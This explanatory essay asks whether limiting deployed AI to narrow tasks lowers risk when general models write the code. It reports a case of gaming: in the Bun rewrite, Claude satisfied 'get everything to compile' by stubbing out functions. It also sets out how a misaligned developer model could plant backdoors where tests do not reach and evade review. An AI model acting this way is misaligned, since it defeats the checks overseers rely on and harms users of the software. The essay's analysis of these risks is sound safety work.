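# Does restricting deployed AI systems to narrow tasks reduce risk when a general model builds them?

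## What does it mean for a system to be narrow when a general model built it?

A narrow AI system does one bounded job, such as reading chest X-rays or calculating a company's wages. A general model does a wide range of jobs, as the large language models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini do. One proposal for making AI safer is to release only narrow systems, on the reasoning that a system that can only read X-rays can do little harm outside radiology. But general models now do much of the work of building narrow systems. A hospital may buy a classifier that only reads X-rays and know nothing about the far more capable model that wrote the training code and sorted the training images.

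Suppose an employer asks a general model to write payroll software that reads timesheets, calculates wages and tax, and sends payment instructions to the bank once a month. The general model is the *developer model*, and the firm that owns it is the *AI company*. The finished code is an *artifact*, as is anything else a developer model produces. The employer's statement of what the program should do and must not do (pay each employee once, pay nobody who is not on the staff list) is the *specification*. Once the employer deploys the program with permission to do only payroll, the program is a *narrow system*.

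A program with one small job can still contain hidden functionality, vulnerabilities and backdoors. The code might do something nobody asked for, such as dropping an hour of overtime whenever a shift crosses midnight or copying the staff list to an outside server. Such behaviour is *hidden functionality* if neither the specification nor the employer's tests reveal it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. A *backdoor* is hidden functionality that someone added on purpose, and it usually lies dormant until a *trigger* activates it, such as a certain date or a certain name on a timesheet.

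### Three senses of "narrow"

"Narrow" can describe what a system is able to do. The payroll program cannot write an essay or search for weaknesses in a bank's website, because it contains only arithmetic, tax tables and a payment format. The word can also describe what people ask the system to do, which is set by instructions and product design. Or it can describe which files, accounts, machines and network connections the operators let the system use.

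A system can have a narrow task and narrow permissions without having narrow capabilities. For example, the employer could skip the program and give the monthly job to a general model, with a standing instruction to prepare the payroll and access to one folder and one bank account. The model would still have all its general capabilities. The two services might look identical to employees, since the same timesheets go in and the same payslips come out, but they can fail in different ways. The program can only do what its code contains, however odd that turns out to be, whereas the general model could do anything it is capable of that its permissions allow and its instructions fail to prevent.

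Narrow capability doesn't guarantee narrow permissions either. A twenty-line clean-up script with an administrator's password can wipe a company's servers.

In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions for AI agents that design physical products. They warn of "excessive agency" when engineers fail to constrain an agent's functionality, permissions or autonomy. Functionality and permissions match the senses of "narrow" above. Autonomy, meaning how much the agent does before a person approves its work, is easiest to treat as one more permission. For example, a payroll system that drafts payments for a clerk to sign has less autonomy than one that sends them.

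All of this concerns the product. The developer model that wrote the payroll program was probably narrow only in the sense that it was assigned that one task for an afternoon.

### What a general model makes, and who can read it

A program is the most readable artifact. Each line has a fixed meaning, and a competent programmer could work through a small payroll program in a few days. But programs quickly become harder to understand as they grow. Claude wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code, the tool programmers use to work with Anthropic's Claude models. People can still read any given page of the code, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the company, nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

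It is hard to tell what a trained model will do by inspecting it. The weights of an X-ray classifier are a file of numbers, often millions of them, and no one can look at the file and see what the classifier will call a tumour. Göpfert and colleagues similarly write that engineers know the mathematics of large language models, but that the models' inner workings are too large and complex for anyone to follow in full. People learn about a trained model mostly by running it on examples.

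Anyone can open one image in a dataset and check its label. But no single image shows what a model will learn from a million of them together, so a reader can inspect every image and still miss it.

Engineers can inspect, simulate and measure physical designs, such as a drawing of a pump or a bracket, and they have long checked such designs. Göpfert and colleagues identify the weak point as requirements that nobody wrote down because they seemed too obvious. They also expect engineers to accept wrong answers from AI systems too readily, because language models make false statements so convincingly.

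One product can contain several of these artifacts. The hospital's classifier comes from a training program, a dataset and a set of weights, and a developer model may have helped produce each. AI companies already use models for this kind of work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model, more capable than any the company had then put on sale, to write software and generate training data. So a developer model may be one that nobody outside the AI company has examined.

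### How much software AI writes

When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that went into the company's production systems. By May 2026 the share was above 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial site that draws on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that the share was above 90 percent by September and that each engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The French trade publication LeMagIT reported the same 90 percent from an earlier version of the filing in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had reasonably argued in 2025, seven months after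 Anthropic's chief executive predicted 90 percent, that the company had not reached that figure.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that the AI-written share of Google's new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent a year later and has since reached 75 percent, and that human developers review this code.

A model can write most of a system's code while people still decide what to build. In the same month that Claude's share of Anthropic's code passed 90 percent, the company said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The difference matters less than it might seem in the payroll case, because a single line of code can introduce a flaw even when a person chose the design.

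Outside the AI companies, public pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) are the best indicator. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, counted 1.9 million carrying Claude Code's mark in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 18,800 a week in December 2025. It treats the count as a minimum because one common way of merging changes removes the mark.

Two rewrites from 2026 give a better sense of what the percentages mean. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust in eleven days in May. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025. The original had 535,496 lines, and the final change added 1,009,272. Up to 64 copies of a Claude model worked at once, and the work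 cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

Sumner did not try to review all million lines, which no person could have done in that time. Two more copies of Claude checked each piece of new code. They saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The code then had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which has more than a million checks, on every platform, and Sumner did not skip or delete any tests. He also read a lot of the new code alongside the original and spot-checked the reviewers' work.

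The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before and stopped working. In one, the developer model left a placeholder number in the code that tracks file names, which cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Every test passed, and the flaw remained until users with very large projects hit the limit. The team has fixed all 19.

In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) pointed out in late July that the project had gone eleven weeks without a tagged release, and that open pull requests from its automated account had nearly doubled in under three weeks, to 2,475. That is fair evidence that the rewrite took longer than eleven days to finish. Still, Claude Code, the tool Claude uses to edit other people's programs, had been running on the new code, which Claude wrote, since 17 June. Willison (2026) found traces of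 the unreleased version in his own installation.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as 800,000 lines of production Rust (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). Toub drove the work and colleagues reviewed it, but no human read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in model usage, according to the same source. It arrived in 128 pull requests while the product kept shipping (InfoQ, 2026, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*).

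Both projects were, if anything, easier to check than usual, because each had a working original whose behaviour served as a very detailed specification. Bun also had years of accumulated tests. An employer who commissions a new payroll program has no such original or tests to check it against.

### Where the harm can come from

The simplest source is honest error, where the developer model tries to do what the employer asked but gets something wrong, as with Bun's placeholder. How often such errors make code insecure is a large, separate question.

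Another source is tampering by a third party, who corrupts the developer model's training data or plants instructions in material it reads while working, so that the artifact serves the third party's ends. Göpfert and colleagues give the example of an attacker's text that causes a design system to add a backdoor or favour a particular supplier.

The remaining source is a *misaligned* developer model, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes and discusses a stricter definition that Anthropic proposed in its August 2026 risk report. Under this definition, a single computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would call it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's stated principles. The definition excludes honest mistakes.

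Misalignment is not cleanly separate from attacks, carelessness and misread instructions. An attacker who poisons training data may succeed by making the developer model misaligned, so Anthropic's report distinguishes "engineered" misalignment from the kind that emerges naturally. thezvi relays a point from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a model that is sloppy when it trains another model can produce a misaligned one. Göpfert and colleagues use "misalignment" for something milder, a gap between the objective as the AI system interprets it and what people meant. This happened on a small scale in the Bun rewrite. Sumner told Claude to get every component to compile, and Claude met the literal request by replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. Claude stopped doing this within hours of Sumner changing the reviewers' instructions.

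An empty function looks the same whether it came from a misreading, an attacker or a model with its own aims, but the source affects where flaws are likely to be. Accidental errors can occur more or less anywhere, including where tests will find them, while a planted flaw is likely to be somewhere the tests don't check.

### An accounting of risk

Four quantities keep these considerations in order:

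*risk = chance a flaw is present × chance checks miss it × chance it is activated × harm the system's permissions allow*

"Checks" here means everything from a colleague's review to *formal verification*, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification. The formula is a way to keep track of the terms, not a published model. Anthropic's risk report splits its risks similarly, into the probability of misalignment, the harm expected from it and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. Thezvi responded that such a split is true by definition and useful only to the extent that anyone can measure the terms, which also applies to the formula here.

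Suppose, using invented numbers, that the payroll program can move $2 million. There is a 10 percent chance that it contains a serious honest error, a 20 percent chance that the tests miss the error, and a 5 percent chance that circumstances ever set it off. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of $2,000. Now suppose a planted backdoor is a hundred times less likely, at 0.1 percent. Whoever planted it chose a spot the tests do not cover and means to use it, so suppose the chances of a miss and of activation are 90 percent each. The expected loss is $1,620, nearly as much as from the honest error.

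An analyst who assumed the backdoor had the same miss and activation rates as the honest error would have arrived at $20. Making that assumption is the main way to misuse the formula. The multiplication is exact as long as each factor is conditional on the ones before it (for example, the chance that checks miss *this* flaw, given that it is present), but the result can be badly wrong when the factors come from separate averages.

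Permissions change the last factor. If the bank refuses to release more than $50,000 without a clerk's signature, the expected losses fall to $50 and about $40. The limit works equally well against an accidental error and a backdoor because it does not depend on what the payroll code contains.

The factors can also affect one another over time. Göpfert and colleagues expect human oversight to relax as AI systems make fewer errors, which would make the remaining flaws more likely to be missed. Using one model as both author and reviewer, as Sumner did, could also link the chance of a flaw to the chance of missing it. Separate copies do not share the author's reasoning, and the Bun reviewers caught real bugs, but they do share the author's training and any blind spots that came with it. The bank's $50,000 limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, which a general model may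 also have written.

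## Which dangers does narrowness remove?

People who want AI companies to release only narrow systems mostly fear a single, very capable system that makes its own long-term plans and resists attempts to stop it. They argue that society can get most of the benefits of AI without building such a system, because most of those benefits come from doing particular jobs well.

### Separating the builder from the product

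K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a detailed version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He started from how people produce AI systems and what they use them for, whereas earlier writers had usually pictured advanced AI as a kind of mind that pursues goals and can rewrite itself to become more intelligent. Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each provide a service, such as translation or aircraft design, and together cover everything a general agent could do.

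He begins with AI research. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research too, and would then speed up its own improvement. This can happen across a research process, without a single system that keeps modifying itself. One tool can search for better network designs while another tests them, and each generation of tools can help build the next.

Drexler then separates development from function. A translation service does not need the machinery for developing translation services, so developers can use huge amounts of data, computing power and time to build the translator, then release it without that machinery. Because the product stays the same after release, they can also test it thoroughly beforehand.

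The tasks are also bounded. A translation system takes in text, outputs a translation and stops. It might translate better if it knew more history, chemistry and psychology than any person does. But developers who optimise it for quality and low cost push it to spend all its computing on the passage, because planning anything else would waste computing.

This is also Drexler's answer to an older worry, known as instrumental convergence, that almost any goal seems to give a capable system reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both would help it reach that goal. He argues that the worry applies to goals that reach indefinitely far into the future. A system whose task ends in two seconds gains nothing from existing next week. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less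 any goal. If so, high intelligence can go with small, short-lived goals.

General ability comes from the whole collection of services. Some interpret a request, others propose designs, and others test the result or monitor it in use. When no service exists for a task, another service develops one.

The argument about goals shows that a very capable system, in Drexler's words, "need not" have open-ended aims, but not that any particular training method will produce a system without them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. An X-ray classifier trained only on images and labels probably has no open-ended aims. This is much less certain for a general model working under instructions to translate.

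That second case is now the common one. Drexler revisited his argument after OpenAI released GPT-4, and still thought the basic picture fitted because people mostly used language models to provide services. But he conceded that he had expected specialised systems to provide the specialised services, whereas a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this weakened but did not destroy his claim that one general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. Depending on the prompt, a language model can play a system with a modest goal or one planning to conquer the world.

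Drexler had already warned in 2019 that AI services bring ample risks, because they could help people build dangerous agents, empower bad actors and make disruptive or addictive products. He now thought language models had made those risks more concrete and urgent, and he expected the main threat to come from careless, malicious or power-hungry people.

In Drexler's 2019 account, the builder could be a collection of narrow tools. In his update, the most striking examples of AI-assisted AI development were language models helping to train language models. Development is still separate from function, but it now involves a general model, often working as an agent. That is close to the kind of system he had argued nobody would need. Whether this moves the danger from the product to its designer is a separate question.

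### Where three properties meet

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a technology-risk non-profit, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy (acting without much oversight), high generality (working across many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing those tasks very well). People have all three, so a machine with all three could replace them wholesale. An auction-bidding bot has only autonomy, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo has high intelligence, but only at one game.

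His definition of narrow AI depends on what people can predict about a system. People can't predict a strong chess program's moves well enough to beat it, but they know it will play chess. With a general model, they may fail to predict even what kinds of things it will do. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it picked up abilities they had not foreseen. The chess comparison assumes that the program can do nothing but play chess, which is true of nearly all chess programs but would not be true of one with a backdoor.

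Aguirre would regulate a system according to how many of the three properties it is strong in. A system strong in none would face no special requirements. An X-ray classifier that matches radiologists would be strong only in intelligence. Its developer could train it freely but might need an approved safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) before deploying it. A system strong in two properties would require registration and independent audits, and one strong in all three would require government approval before training began.

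He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited scope that it was designed and trained for. Self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, would stay under existing rules.

Aguirre points out difficulties with his own scheme. Pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others. For example, driving reliably turned out to take extensive knowledge of the world, even though it sounds like a narrow task. He also says that calling a system a tool doesn't make it safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

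In one appendix, Aguirre does account for the builder, by proposing that companies report the total computation behind each model. For a model trained on a larger model's outputs, that total includes the larger model's training. Suppose a general model labels the images for a small X-ray classifier, and training the general model took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training the classifier itself might take a hundred-millionth as many, but its reported total would still be about 10²⁶. The developer could still claim the exemption for narrowness, and the builder would then not affect liability.

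### What proposed limits on superintelligence leave alone

Current proposals to ban or delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) mostly leave narrow systems alone, though they do it in different ways.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and require approval for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research towards more capable general models, but explicitly exempt safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. Many narrow systems would fall below the training limits anyway. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a fiftieth of the approval threshold.

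In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most narrow systems would fall outside this definition and so wouldn't need an exemption. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

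ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the British parliament, defines superintelligence without reference to breadth. The definition covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The bill would also restrict work to improve certain dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks without human direction, however narrow the system. It would not cover ordinary payroll software, because it counts software as AI only if it behaves in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance.

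None of these proposals is close to taking effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The British bill is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the American bill is also unlikely to win much support. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government will not support the ban but is considering narrower measures.

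The proposals differ more sharply over the general model that builds the narrow systems. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing general models, and so keep building narrow products with them. The group adds that once AI could substantially automate AI development, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people run models. That point looks closer now than it did in late 2025, because Anthropic credits Claude with leading about a quarter of its AI research and development. ControlAI's bill would make it a crime to pursue AI development in which AI systems do much of the work, unless a person approves the goals and methods before each major stage. A company might therefore break the law by leaving a general model to design and train an X-ray classifier by itself, even though the classifier would be legal.

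### How narrowness lowers risk

A narrow system is safer partly because it has no abilities beyond its task. A payroll program made of arithmetic and tax tables cannot notice that the finance director is on holiday and work out how to exploit the absence. It can cause harm only through what is already in its code or through someone who takes control of it. The lack of other abilities mainly lowers the chance of activation, one of the four factors in the risk formula, because the program will not search for an opportunity to cause harm. A general model doing the same job keeps all its abilities, so this protection is largely lost.

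A system without lasting aims has a similar advantage. If a translation system starts afresh with each document, it has nowhere to keep a plan between documents. Developers can lose this advantage without noticing. For instance, they might let a general model keep notes from month to month so that it remembers how the company handles overtime, but the model could also keep a plan in those notes.

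A narrow job also allows tighter permissions. Under the *principle of least privilege*, a long-standing rule in computer security, each program and each user should have only the permissions that the job requires. A program that calculates wages needs to read timesheets, but it doesn't need to read the chief executive's email, install software or connect to arbitrary websites, so whoever runs it should block all three. Drexler makes the related point that even when nobody can read an AI component's inner workings, people can still decide how much computing power it gets, which channels it can communicate through and whether it can change.

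This is the most dependable benefit of narrowness for a product built by a general model, because limits like the bank's $50,000 cap on payroll payments protect against both accidents and backdoors. But the limits have to work, and someone must have correctly identified what the job requires. Programs often get broad permissions because that is easier than listing the ones they need.

A small task is also easier to specify and test. The full specification for sorting a list is that the output must contain exactly the items that went in, in order. A short, separate program can check every answer against that specification, even if nobody has read the sorting code. Nobody could write such a checker for a system that handles an office's correspondence, because people would disagree about what a good reply was. Easy checking lowers the chance that a wrong answer gets through, but it won't reveal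 whether the program also sent a copy of the list to someone. Blocking network access helps prevent that.

### The same flaw with different permissions

Suppose a developer model writes a routine that sorts records. The routine may have a serious flaw. When a record contains a certain unusual string of characters, the computer runs the rest of the record as commands.

Suppose two companies use the same sorting routine. One puts it in a service that receives a list and returns it in order, with no access to the network or to stored files. The other puts it in a maintenance program that sorts activity logs on all its servers and runs with administrator rights, so it can read, change or delete anything on them. Someone who managed to run commands inside the sorting service could crash it or scramble a list, while the same access to the maintenance program would let them wipe the company's servers.

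| | Sorting service | Maintenance program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the flaw is present | 2% | 2% |
| Chance checks miss it | 25% | 25% |
| Chance it is activated | 10% | 10% |
| Harm the permissions allow | $4,000 | $20 million |
| Expected loss | $2 | $10,000 |

Changing only the fourth factor changes the expected loss 5,000-fold. To reduce the maintenance program's expected loss to $2 through better checking alone, the company would have to cut the chance of missing the flaw from 25 percent to 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000. If the program only needs to read the logs and write sorted copies, the company could instead remove its administrator rights, which might take an afternoon.

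In practice the first three factors would not stay exactly equal. An attacker who knew about the flaw would much rather use it against the maintenance program. If that raised the chance of activation to 50 percent, the expected loss would be $50,000. The company might also review a program with administrator rights more carefully, which would reduce the expected loss.

The $4,000 figure assumes that nobody relies much on the order of the sorting service's list. If a hospital used the same service to rank patients waiting for urgent surgery, a scrambled list could kill someone, even though the service has no network access and no files. Permissions limit what a program can do directly but not how people and other programs use its answers.

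### Small tasks with high stakes

Aguirre allows for this problem in a footnote. He thinks an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses should probably face stricter rules than its breadth alone would suggest, even if it only answers questions and knows about nothing else.

Power-grid control is dangerous more directly, because the job itself requires permission to disconnect parts of the network, which is enough to cause a blackout. A control system has to keep electricity supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, and it may need to change how much power stations produce or disconnect parts of the network to do so. This is a bounded job that doesn't require the ability to write essays or browse the web. But least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its job requires, would still leave the controller able to cause a blackout. Engineers can limit how fast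 it changes anything and install separate equipment that overrides it, but it can't do its job if they remove its ability to disconnect parts of the network.

A program that generates encryption keys needs hardly any permissions. It can be short and run without network access or administrator rights. The key it produces is a secret number that other software uses to encrypt messages or bank transfers, and anyone who can guess it can read everything it protects. A 256-bit key should be one of 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, far too many to search. If a flawed program chose from only 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, an attacker who knew which trillion could try them all. The key would still look like an ordinary random number to its owner. To meet its specification, a key must be unpredictable to everyone else, which depends on how the program chose it. Inspecting the key itself, unlike inspecting a sorted list,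 therefore reveals very little about whether the program worked correctly.

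## Why might the danger lie in the designer and not the product?

A program that picks encryption keys from only a trillion possibilities is insecure, and its designer may have made it that way by mistake or on purpose. Some critics of narrow deployment worry most about deliberate flaws. If a general model has aims of its own, it might need only a small program in the right place to achieve them.

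The argument takes five premises:

1. The developer model has aims that its developers and users did not intend.
2. It can foresee how people will use the artifact.
3. It can shape the artifact to serve those aims.
4. People cannot tell that it has done so.
5. People use the artifact somewhere that gives the flaw serious consequences.

The list is a reconstruction from a debate that goes back to 2012, and few people in that debate had payroll software in mind.

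An aim in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a behavioural sign of one, which is that a system reliably produces an outcome that would almost never come about without an aim. One weak key generator is probably a bug. But if a model wrote weak generators for companies whose messages it could exploit and sound ones for everyone else, a bug would be a poor explanation.

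### If a premise fails

This argument depends on the developer model having unintended aims. A model without such aims may still write flawed code, but the flaws would not serve any purpose of its own.

Suppose the general model has harmful aims but cannot foresee where its work will be used. If it writes a sorting routine without knowing whether the code will run in an isolated service or with administrator rights on every server, it would have to plant flaws blindly. Most of them would achieve nothing, and each would give someone another chance to notice the sabotage. A company could exploit this by splitting a job into pieces and hiding their purpose from the model. That would be hard with payroll software, though, because the model has to know it is calculating tax to write the calculation.

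The model also needs some freedom in how it designs the artifact. A request to alphabetize 300 names has one right answer, but endlessly many programs would meet a request for one that alphabetizes names, and some of them do other things as well.

If people can tell that a flaw was planted, it is evidence about the designer and gives them a reason to recheck everything else the designer wrote. Even weak checks are therefore useful against a designer that sabotages often. Suppose checks have only a 10 percent chance of catching each planted flaw, independently of the others. A model that planted flaws in 50 programs would escape notice altogether about one time in 200, while a model that waited for a single valuable opportunity would escape nine times in ten.

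Finally, the flaw may be somewhere it can do little damage, like a payroll backdoor constrained by the bank's $50,000 limit. Narrow deployment reduces risk mainly by limiting the damage a flaw can do.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. This is more likely than it would be if they were independent, because foresight, skill at shaping an artifact and skill at concealment all tend to come with general capability. If each premise had an independent 50 percent chance, all five would hold about 3 percent of the time. But if a model with one of these three abilities almost always has the other two, the three premises about them count as roughly one, and the figure rises to about 12.5 percent.

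### The tool AI debate

Holden Karnofsky made an early argument against the first premise in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing an institute that wanted to work out how to give powerful AI agents safe goals. The institute has since been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected a safer option, a tool like Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He described such a tool as a program that calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then explains the result to a person. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. He wrote that a tool might misunderstand a question, but there was no reason to expect it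 to trick anyone, because it had no motivations.

Karnofsky also imagined a general designer, but one without aims. He suggested that a very capable tool could help people work out how to build safe agents, and that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that the explaining step hid much of the difficulty. If someone asks a chess computer why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. Programmers could tell the tool to pick whichever explanation gives the user the most accurate beliefs. But the tool would then choose its words by their effect on a person, and it is hard to specify safely which effects it should seek.

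Yudkowsky also argued that an AI system able to beat humanity at problems like the Rubik's Cube proof would have to do original research and write its own code. Researchers needed decades of mathematics, and special programs running on a computer cluster, to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any scrambled cube. The output of a very capable tool would therefore often be software, or depend on software the tool had written.

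A general model that writes programs blurs Karnofsky's distinction between explaining an action and carrying it out. A driver can look at a suggested route and reject it, but a program acts on its own once someone runs it. Someone who runs 800,000 lines of code that no human has read in full has approved them only in a limited sense.

A designer with no aims of its own could still put an agent into a product. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) considers a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. The AI system is itself one of the most useful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. A developer model asked for the best payroll service might recommend itself, with access to the bank account. An employer who wanted a narrow program could refuse, provided the recommendation was stated openly.

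The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will choose agents anyway, partly because they are faster. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. As approvers grow lax and lose their skills, they may eventually do more harm than good. In chess matches that paired people with computers, the human partners at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

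Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better when it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and how to structure its network. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Many of these choices happen during development, so the argument applies more to designers than to products. An X-ray classifier that only outputs a label could easily come from an agent that chose its training images and its network. Gwern mentions in passing that building a tool might require another AI system that is itself dangerous. But he shows at most that the best designers will be agents, which is only part of the first premise. An agent that tunes a classifier might aim only for a lower error rate, which is what its developers want.

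### Who coordinates the services?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem for Drexler's collection of bounded services in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many jobs are also hard to divide cleanly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to hold and keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work.

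Some system must also choose and combine the services for each new task. Ngo called this an overseer, and thought it would need to know a lot about the world and be able to follow complex plans over long periods. It couldn't stop halfway through a project the way a translation system can stop after each passage. If it had aims of its own, it could use every narrow service to pursue them. A developer model that decides which components a product needs, then writes and tests them, does much the same job.

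Ngo also expected that if many services needed similar abilities, merging them into one system would be more efficient. Matthew Barnett similarly argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) that Drexler had neglected foundation models, the general models that developers train once and then adapt to many jobs. Events have since supported Ngo's view on this point, as Drexler largely concedes. Ngo still thought that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent.

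### Could people check a superhuman designer's work?

Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim about checking in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that no AI output is both simple enough for people to check first and powerful enough to achieve what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. If people already knew a plan that would work, they wouldn't need an AI system to find it. So the system must know something about the world that they don't, and they can't use their own knowledge to trace everything the plan would do. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study it and still not understand why cold air would come out.

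Yudkowsky moves too quickly from what people can find to what they can check. Finding a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube may take an ingenious program, but anyone can check one by making the 20 turns. Gwern, drawing on Bostrom, allows that people can check some answers easily and a random sample of others with more effort. A Rubik's Cube solution is easy to check because people only care whether it solves the cube. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for plans that act on the whole world, because people also care about the countless side effects.

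Most software falls somewhere in between. Running a payroll takes no superhuman discovery, so the argument about pivotal acts doesn't apply directly. But Yudkowsky adds that nobody can be sure of foreseeing every effect of a plan made by someone equally smart who is trying to fool them. A reviewer is in that position when she reads code by a dishonest programmer as skilled as she is. She can still reject code she can't follow and ask for something simpler, or run the new program alongside the old one for months before it handles real money.

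*AGI Ruin* also objects that weak, safe systems don't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is very safe but wouldn't prevent this. That may be a good reason not to rely on narrow systems for protection against other people's AI, but it doesn't affect whether a narrow product is safe to use.

### A designer without aims

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace unintended aims to how companies train general models. Models learn to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes lie. Developers then reward models for achieving results, which can give them a goal that matches the intended one only during training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.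 Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Drexler (2019) raises the possibility that agents are easier to train than services, in which case developers might create an agent without realising it. How far today's models have such aims is a separate, empirical question.

Bengio's group proposes a general system, Scientist AI, that would avoid both sources. They hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act and goals, and that removing any one removes most of the risk of losing control. While a narrow system has limited intelligence, Scientist AI would keep broad intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities. One part would propose theories that explain the data, and another would average over those theories to answer questions, such as how likely a drug is to work. The system would treat a sentence in its data as proof only that someone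 wrote it, and would separately estimate how likely it is to be true. Since each question has one correct probability given the data, the system would have little room to choose an answer for the effects that answer would have.

If this worked, it would undermine the premises that the designer has aims and that it can shape its output to serve them. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to help build more capable AI, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. But Scientist AI outputs probabilities, so to get payroll software from it, someone would have to add code that generates candidate programs and queries it for the probability that each would cause harm. They acknowledge that added code could also turn Scientist AI into an agent, by repeatedly querying it about what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

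The 2026 paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

If we group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

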